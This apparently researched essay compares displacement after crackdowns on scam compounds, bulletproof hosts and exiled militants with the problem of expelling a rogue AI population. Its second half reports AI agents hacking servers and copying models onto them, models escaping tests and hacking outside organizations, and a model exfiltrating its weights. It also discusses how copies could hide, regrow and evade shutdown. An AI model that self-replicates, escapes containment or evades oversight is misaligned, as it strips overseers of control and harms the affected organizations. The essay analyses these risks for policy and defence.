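Cambodia started a year-long crackdown on scam compounds in July 2025. Amnesty International counted 86 compounds there in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026), but in August it announced that none were left (ABC News, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026).

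Amnesty's numbers contradict the idea that the crackdown had worked by April, but the industry may have grown by less than 60%, because some compounds were splitting into smaller operations and Amnesty may also have become better at finding compounds.

Many of the bosses had moved. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that most were Chinese or Taiwanese, and that they set up again in hotels, restaurants and apartments in Cambodia and in countries as far away as Croatia and Nigeria. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Researchers put the increase down to syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar for a country with relaxed visa rules and weak enforcement.

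In October, police in Vietnam charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over a romance-scam operation in a rented hotel. The group had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia and started work in June. It avoided hiring Vietnamese staff or cheating Vietnamese people, presumably because local complaints would have brought the police sooner. Police estimated that the group had taken nearly $2 million.

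A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person operation there costs less than $4,000 to start. A new operation could therefore recover its costs from a single victim. Gangs can buy scam scripts, stolen data and money laundering on the messaging app Telegram, and secondhand phones and computers are easy to find. Experienced managers were also posting their CVs online, listing the languages they spoke and the size of the teams they had run.

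The crackdown hurt the workers most. Thousands were stranded without money or papers, and scam bosses tried to rehire them because the workers already knew the job. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work for the American aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that the authorities had closed buildings and arrested forced laborers but left most of the owners and managers alone.

The crackdown's effect on total harm is unclear. UNODC estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Koroleva 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). Thairath, a Thai newspaper, compares this with $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023 and calls it at least a threefold rise, but the bottom of the 2025 range is only 2.4 times the top of the 2023 range. The 2025 figure also covers six months before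 Cambodia's crackdown began, so it is weak evidence of whether the crackdown worked. At best it shows that years of smaller raids across the region had not stopped losses from growing.

### Hosting companies that reopen under new names

*Bulletproof hosts* rent servers to criminals and ignore abuse complaints. They are useful for studying displacement because outsiders can watch them move. Every network on the internet has a public number and announces which addresses it controls, so researchers can often see an old network shrink while a new one grows.

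Stark Industries, a British-registered company with Moldovan owners, appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and became a major source of pro-Russian cyberattacks. The European Union sanctioned the company and its owners on 20 May 2025. But according to *One Step Ahead* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, the press had published the owners' names from a leaked document twelve days earlier, and Stark had begun moving its Russian internet addresses to another company in April. Nine days after the sanctions, Stark was operating as THE.Hosting under a Dutch company that claimed to be a recruitment firm. Recorded Future found "no significant or lasting disruption".

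The sanctions also left out some of the businesses Stark depended on. According to Recorded Future, they did not list Stark's parent company. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), they missed MIRhosting, a Dutch firm that connected Stark to the rest of the internet.

On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men, including MIRhosting's operator. Customers received a message saying their data was lost, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The operator denied that the change to THE.Hosting was meant to evade sanctions.

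*Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*, by ELLIO, another security company, describes the operation after the raid as having "shrunk, not relocated". ELLIO runs decoy servers that record attempts to find weak spots. About 20 addresses from THE.Hosting probed the decoys on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. Eight days after the raid, about a third of the address ranges the network had recently used were gone from the internet, and none had reappeared under another network's number.

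This worked better than the sanctions, but eight days is a short time. Probing is also a poor measure of attacks, because customers share servers and ELLIO thought at least some of it was unrelated to the pro-Russian hackers.

Other cases from the same period show similarly quick recoveries:

| Target | Pressure | First recovery | Later measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, May 2025 | New name after 9 days | New network probing decoys by August 2025 |
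| Aeza | US sanctions, July 2025 | Addresses moving after 19 days | New sanctions on its front company in November |
| NoName057(16) | Police operation, July 2025 | Attacks resumed within days | About 10% more attack commands over eight months |
| Yalishanda | House arrest in Russia, by April 2026 | New hosts took some of his customers | 64% of customers' domains active in June |
| THE.Hosting | Seizure of servers, May 2026 | Probing never stopped | A third of recent address ranges gone after 8 days |

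Silent Push, a security company, saw IP addresses belonging to Aeza, a Russian web host, start moving to a firm called Hypercore 19 days after the United States sanctioned Aeza. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as Aeza's front in November, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). By then, Aeza had been using Hypercore for about four months.

NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacker group, had used Stark's servers. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) reports 56,231 attack commands in the eight months before the police operation and 61,666 in the eight months after, an increase from about 7,000 a month to 7,700. The article gives a monthly average of 6,300 for the earlier period, which doesn't match its own total and makes the increase look twice as big. More commands don't necessarily mean more damage, but it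 is hard to argue that the operation slowed the group down.

Yalishanda is the online name of Alexander Volosovik, a Russian who had run one of the best-known bulletproof hosts for years. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned his companies in November 2025, but his main service did not collapse until late April 2026, around the time a Moscow court put him under house arrest in a financial fraud case. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 of his customers' domains. In June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still used his servers.

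The arrest seems to have done more than the sanctions, but an unknown share of the 36% drop might have happened anyway. Criminals often abandon domains after a few weeks, and Intel 471 gives no figure for how many would have gone dark without the arrest. At least two newer hosts picked up business, one run by a man who had reportedly resold yalishanda's services. These newcomers may be less careful and so easier to catch, which means breaking up an established host can still be worthwhile even when its customers find another.

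### Do state sponsors help groups survive?

Carter's 2012 article *A blessing or a curse?* used new data on terrorist groups and their sponsors to test whether militant groups usually survive longer with state support, which case studies can't establish. It separated two ways a group can end, by falling apart from within or by being destroyed by the government it attacks. Money and other resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together, but groups whose sponsor also gave them a safe haven were more likely to be destroyed by force.

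Carter's explanation is that a host whose territory the target government might attack can protect itself by passing on information about the group it shelters. A haven also makes a group easier to find. On this view, states applying pressure should sometimes leave an actor where it is and try to influence the host. Sudan proposed something close to this when it offered to watch bin Laden.

Carter's result may also arise because governments try hardest to destroy the most dangerous groups, and those groups may be the ones that find hosts. In that case, the haven itself would not have shortened their lives. The study also compares groups with and without sponsors, but doesn't follow groups after they lose one. A group that has just lost its host may be weaker, but it may also have escaped a host that was about to betray it.

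Losing a sponsor may also matter less to groups with other sources of money. Some evidence suggests that when the United States puts a group on its terrorist list, making it a crime to support it, attacks fall only if the group depends on private funding. Al-Qaeda depended heavily on private donors after 1996, but the State Department did not list it until the autumn of 1999, according to the 9/11 Commission.

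### Conditions that went with lasting loss

The table compares the main cases on four conditions that could make a loss permanent. Some of the answers are judgment calls.

| Move | Did distance hurt? | Did the new host restrain it? | Did it lose things it could not soon replace? | Was a court ready? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLO to Lebanon, 1970–71 | No | Hardly | No | No | Stronger within five years |
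| PLO to Tunis, 1982 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weaker for at least five years |
| Taylor to Nigeria, 2003 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | In custody after 31 months |
| Khalid Sheikh Mohammed to Afghanistan, 1996 | No | No | No | Yes | Planning the September 11 attacks |
| Bin Laden to Afghanistan, 1996 | No | Hardly | For about two years | No | Stronger within five years |
| Stark to a Dutch company, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Running under a new name in nine days |

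Distance mattered to the PLO because it had fought across a land border, and to Taylor because his power came from controlling Liberia. It made little difference to bin Laden, who could send small teams abroad, and none to Stark.

A strong government in the new haven helps only if it is willing to act. Nigeria could have stopped Taylor at any time but let him escape at the last moment, and it seems to have treated his recapture as urgent only because of American pressure. Qatar was capable of holding Khalid Sheikh Mohammed but did not.

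How hard a lost asset is to replace matters more than its value. The PLO could not rebuild an army on Israel's border from Tunis, and Taylor could not replace the country he had ruled. Bin Laden lost most of his property, but he found new donors, and his attacks cost little. Stark kept its most important assets, its internet addresses, because it had time to transfer them. Warning time may deserve its own column. Stark had at least twelve days' notice and Mohammed may have had months, while Nigeria's announcement gave Taylor just enough time to reach the border.

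An open indictment was essential in Taylor's case because it allowed the court to wait until politics changed in Liberia, but Mohammed's case shows that an open indictment isn't enough on its own.

Six hand-picked cases can't establish which of these conditions matters most. The PLO in Tunis and Taylor in Nigeria had both lost assets that were hard to replace and were far from where they had fought, so the two effects can't be separated. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few. The PLO and Taylor had also suffered military defeats before they left, and those defeats alone might explain their decline.

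Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the exiles who later did something terrible or stood trial. Those who gave up after moving abroad would rarely make the news. A fairer study would list everyone a government expelled and trace what became of them. Sudan would be a good first case, since bin Laden was only one of the foreigners it told to leave in 1996.

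## Whether a rogue AI population can be expelled

A *rogue AI population* is a group of copies of an AI system that run, pay for themselves and replicate outside any human's control. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported one. But AI models can already do several things such a population would need to do, so it is worth asking whether a state could remove one from its territory and whether doing so would reduce harm.

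### What AI models have done so far

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported what they believe is the first test in which AI models broke into a computer and installed a working copy of a model on it. Each run began with an AI agent (a model that can carry out computer tasks by itself) on one server and a website with a deliberate security flaw on another. The researchers told the agent to break into the second server and set up a model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

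Several of the models often refused, so the success rate depends heavily on whether one counts the refusals.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
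| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models could copy themselves because anyone can download their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Claude and GPT models' weights stay on their companies' servers, so those models installed a copy of Qwen instead. The Claude and GPT results show how well a strong model can install a copy of another model, but not that it could copy its own weights.

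In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt and did not intervene again. Each copy broke into the next machine and started a new copy there. The third break-in was complete after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

For the larger Qwen model, the success rate without refusals was 19% on the first break-in in a chain, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one try, all three would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A real population could try many times, though, and a single success would add another copy that could also keep trying.

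The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no other defenses, and login details for the whole machine were stored where the agent could find them. The agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine had the powerful chips a model needs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers with such chips that are reachable and vulnerable. However, the best Claude result rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so the newest models may already do better than these figures.

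The agents in this study copied a model because the researchers told them to, so the study doesn't show whether a model would try without such an instruction. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus took steps to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests.

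AI agents have also left test environments without anyone intending it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more cases, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). In each case, a Claude model got into an outside organization's real systems, and the organization had not noticed. In August, ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reported that Meta had also disclosed autonomous hacking.

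The Claude models were looking for hidden information as part of a security exercise. They had been told, wrongly, that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests. The older models carried on after finding evidence that they were on the real internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and the ABC News report does not mention any model copying itself. These incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but only weak evidence that a rogue population would form.

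A rogue population might also start inside an AI company, on the company's own chips. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a pilot exercise to assess this kind of risk from the agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### The rogue replication scenario

In November 2024, METR researchers Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes described the wider scenario in a *rogue replication threat model*, which treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. The scenario was hypothetical at the time, since no one had shown that a model could both break into a machine and copy itself there.

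AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release. The companies may think replication is not very dangerous without other abilities, but they relaxed these rules while models were quickly getting better at it.

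People who take the scenario seriously disagree about how large a rogue population could become. Some think that even a worldwide effort might fail to shut down every copy of an AI about as capable as a person. Others reply that a large population would be easier to detect, and that governments can block payments for computing more easily than they can stop the online crime that might fund the copies. Both sides could be right, because a few hundred well-hidden copies might survive for years without being able to grow into millions.

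### Leaving without going away

Bin Laden was gone from Sudan once his plane left Khartoum. A program, however, moves to another country by making a copy there, and the original keeps running until someone deletes it. The program may also have had copies abroad for months before the host acts.

Expelling a program can therefore only mean stopping the copies on one state's territory. The best-haven argument fails here because the population may already be using several havens.

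Companies can do something similar. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quoted a legal argument that a company run by an algorithm could escape a government's control by replicating itself abroad and then dissolving at home, leaving the government with an empty legal shell. This matters because a rogue AI population would probably want its own companies to rent servers and hold money.

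Stored copies make removal even harder. A copy that is not running needs disk space but no special chips. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A population could lose every running copy and restart months later from a file.

If the population uses a model that anyone can download, the weights hardly matter. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent fetched the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. The population's distinctive assets would then be its instructions, records of its actions, passwords and money. These take up much less space than the weights and are easier to hide.

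### How quickly a population could recover

A simple model shows what a partial removal achieves. All of the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a host removes a share *s* of the copies and the rest double every *d* days. They can keep doing so as long as they find spare *compute*, meaning chips and the electricity to run them. The population returns to its old size after

*d* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) days.

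If the host removes 60% of 1,000 copies, the remaining 400 have to grow 2.5-fold to get back to 1,000. If they double every 30 days, that takes about 40 days.

| Share removed | Copies left | Days to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 30 |
| 60% | 400 | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 199 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 299 |

Removing the first 900 copies gains the host 100 days. Going from 99% to 99.9% removal gains another 100 days and requires finding only nine more copies, but those nine are likely to be the best hidden, and some may be in other countries.

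The population would have kept growing without the removal, so these figures also show how far the removal sets it back. After a 60% removal, it is always 40 days behind where it would otherwise have been. The removal can't backfire in this simple version, but it could if the surviving copies spread faster than the old population did, perhaps because the host found all the careless ones. If the survivors doubled every 25 days instead of every 30, they would catch up after about 200 days, and from then on the population would be larger than if the host had left it alone.

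Repeated removals work much better than single ones. Suppose several states together remove 60% of all copies every 30 days, and the survivors double in that time. The population then changes by a factor of 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, each month, and after a year it has shrunk to about 7% of its original size. If the same states act only every 60 days, the survivors double twice and the population grows by 60% each time. To shrink the population, the states have to act again before it recovers, which takes about 40 days in this example.

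So far the model has assumed that the survivors can always find more compute. Suppose instead that the 400 remaining copies are all outside the host state and that the compute they could rent or steal there has room for *K* copies in total. Their growth slows in proportion to how full it is. Returning to 1,000 copies then takes

*d* × log₂[1000(*K* − 400) / (400(*K* − 1000))] days,

as long as *K* is greater than 1,000.

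| Room for copies elsewhere | Days to return to 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- |
| Unlimited | 40 |
| 2,000 | 60 |
| 1,250 | 93 |
| 1,100 | 124 |
| 500 | Never: the population levels off at 500 |

If there were room for only 500 copies elsewhere, losing the host would permanently cut the population in half. The effect of expulsion depends on how much compute the population can actually get, which is much less than all the chips outside the host state. Other governments can reduce that amount before anyone presses the host, for example by getting cloud companies to check who their customers are and by fixing vulnerable servers. If they don't, expelling the population may just send it to data centers in their own countries.

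### What carries over from the Sudan case

A host can profit from the actor it harbors. Bin Laden invested in Sudan and paid the Taliban. A rogue population could rent servers, buy electricity and pay taxes through front companies, or offer a government hacking and research. Sudan knew who bin Laden was, but a government might not know at first that it is hosting a rogue population, because a data center's operator might see only a customer who pays on time. The government harbors the population, in the sense used for Sudan, only once it finds out and lets the population stay.

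Unlike Sudan, a host that knows it is harboring rogue AIs can fake an expulsion by deleting the copies that other states have found, taking credit for doing so, and secretly keeping one. In the invented payoff comparison for Sudan, expelling the guest was worth −5 points. A faked expulsion, which keeps the 4 points of the guest's value, would be worth −1 if nobody found out and −7 if the states pressing the host did and withdrew their concessions. The host would do better by cheating unless it thought the chance of discovery was above two-thirds. Those states therefore need some way to inspect for remaining copies, although they needed no inspections to see that bin Laden had left Sudan.

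The United States asked Sudan to make bin Laden leave, and Sudan did. It would be a similar mistake to demand that a host shut down particular servers or get the AI population off its territory, because the copies could meet either demand by moving. A demand to remove one named model would also be too narrow, since the population could switch to another.

A better demand would cover every copy the host can find, running or stored, as well as the population's accounts and money. It would also include the records that could lead investigators to copies elsewhere, and those records might be more useful than the removal itself.

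States need to know who or what is responsible before they can make such a demand. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research institute RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack was a key need, because the answer would shape the international response. A host could say that the copies belonged to criminals or to a foreign intelligence service. It might even believe this, and the states pressing it might be unable to prove otherwise.

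In 1996, American officials had no agreed recipient for bin Laden. A rogue AI would not need one because its host can delete it, which is probably the biggest advantage that states would have over those officials.

Nobody would control the destination of an expelled AI population. Bin Laden flew to a province of Afghanistan that was run by a local council during a war. An AI population could go to hacked servers and home computers in dozens of countries at once, none of which had chosen to host it. It could also rent servers from criminal hosting companies that reopen under new names after sanctions. The Americans could at least tell Sudan that they objected to bin Laden going to Somalia, but a host that deletes its copies of the AI has no say over where the others are.

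Other parts of the case hardly apply to AI. A program has no citizenship to lose, and few of the host's supporters are likely to protest its deletion. Bin Laden lost most of his businesses when he moved, but an AI population that already had copies and money abroad might lose little besides the servers it was renting.

### What surrender would mean

Surrendering a rogue population could mean that the host deletes the copies, gives up the hardware or hands over the weights, and each would have different effects.

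Deletion is the host's quickest option. It stops the copies the host has found, but the host can't prove that it has found them all or that it hasn't kept one. Deletion may also destroy evidence of where the rest are. If the host doesn't fix the security flaw that let the copies in, other copies can return to the same machines.

Seizing the hardware is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and watch what happens to them. It also takes away compute that the population would otherwise use again. But many of the machines might belong to hospitals, universities or businesses that did not know the AIs were running on them. A government would need strong reasons to take a hospital's servers, and would probably have to return them once the AIs had been removed.

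Handing over the weights for study could help investigators learn what the system can do and recognize its copies elsewhere. But if the model was very capable, the state that received it would gain a powerful tool, and that state's rivals would object. The recipient would also have to keep the model contained, and the incidents of July 2026 showed that even leading AI companies sometimes fail at this. Both sides might accept a joint team that examined the model in one place, though they would have to agree on the place.

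Investigators would probably do best to copy the records, secure one set of weights and then delete everything else. If they deleted first, they would lose their best chance of finding the AI's copies abroad.

### Chips, power and worldwide shutdowns

The main reason for hope is that every running copy needs a physical machine and electricity. The machines suited to large models are expensive, and most are in data centers. The United States and China have the most. A government can visit a data center, ask who its customers are and cut its power.

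Running a population would also cost money. Air and colleagues put the price of renting chips for the larger Qwen model at $5 to $8 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $120,000 to $192,000 a day. The smaller models need $1 to $2 an hour, or $24,000 to $48,000 a day for 1,000 copies. A population that paid for its compute would have to earn that much and would leave a trail of payments, while one that stole it would risk discovery by the owners.

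Stealing compute also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and activity on chips that should be idle. But these traces are easy to miss because AI companies and their customers move large models every day. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments, while companies typically take 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite.

The hardware advantage may also shrink, because the smaller Qwen models already come close to running on a high-end home computer, and there are far more home computers than data centers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended better protection of model weights to governments. That would help keep the strongest models out of a rogue population, but not models that are already public.

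If a rogue AI population had already spread around the world, the options would be much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened human survival or the American government.

The most drastic option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the effect would be uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding, similar to some data centers, weakens the pulse by a factor of ten. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid that people depend on, and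 other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.

Vermeer's second option was to shut down the internet. This would require control of most of the large companies that carry its traffic, many of them outside the United States, or of the 12 organizations that run its central address directory. Nine of those 12 are American, which makes the directory the easier target. But a program could bypass the directory by using numerical addresses, much as a person can dial a phone number without looking it up. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. At best, these measures would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating, and people would then have to find and remove them without the internet.

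The third option was to release other AI programs that would compete with the rogue copies for compute or hunt them down. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the others, partly because these programs could use whole data centers while the rogue copies would have to use whatever machines they could find. It was also the most speculative option, and people might lose control of these programs too.

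He concluded that existing tools probably would not work reliably, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His conclusion is persuasive for the extreme case he chose. It is less discouraging about a smaller population in a few known places, because he deliberately left out the local measures a host state would use, such as cutting power to a data center or isolating a network. He expected these measures to do less collateral damage and thought that advance planning could let many countries take them at the same time.

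In the regrowth model, a cooperative host could probably remove most of the copies in its own data centers, and a few cooperative hosts could limit the compute available elsewhere. Finding the last few copies would be much harder. Keeping the population small seems more realistic than eliminating it.

### What a host state owes other states

No treaty appears to specifically require a state to remove a rogue AI population from its territory. Several rules come close, but governments wrote them with people in mind.

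Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001) requires states to deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts. It could apply to people who used a rogue AI population for terrorism or helped it commit terrorist acts. It is much harder to apply to a program that nobody controls, and a population that lived off fraud might not count as terrorist. Cybercrime treaties require their members to punish hackers and help each other's investigations, but a rogue population might have no human hacker to punish.

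A broader duty comes from the 1949 Corfu Channel case. Two British warships had struck mines in the channel, off Albania, and the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This duty would apply to a host that knows about a harmful AI population and does nothing. But it depends on what the host knew, and governments disagree about whether it binds them in the same way online. In 2015 a group of UN experts listed a similar rule for cyberspace as a voluntary norm.

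The Security Council could create a specific duty by declaring a population a threat to international peace, as it did over Sudan's failure to hand over the three suspects. Either the United States or China could veto such a resolution. If the population was running in one of those countries, or if one of them found it useful, the Council would probably do nothing.

In September 2026, US and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments said they had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls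 AI "SI" (for "super intelligence"), President Trump's preferred name for it.

Neither quoted passage mentions a duty to stop, delete or hand over anything. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

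As EconoTimes describes it, the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. That works if an American company loses control of an American model. It is less clear who would have to report an AI population that began with a Chinese model, changed it, and now ran on hacked servers in Brazil, which would not be part of the channel.

Even before the incidents of 2026, experts had limited optimism overall about legal measures. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) found this when they asked 24 specialists in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of law and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The specialists were all based in the United States, so the result does not show what Chinese experts or those in smaller host states would accept.

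The channel could still be useful in a dispute with a host. Sudan kept telling the Security Council that it could not find the three suspects. If Washington or Beijing warned the other about copies in a particular data center and included technical details, the recipient could not easily claim ignorance later. Under the rule from the Corfu Channel case, it might then have a duty to act.
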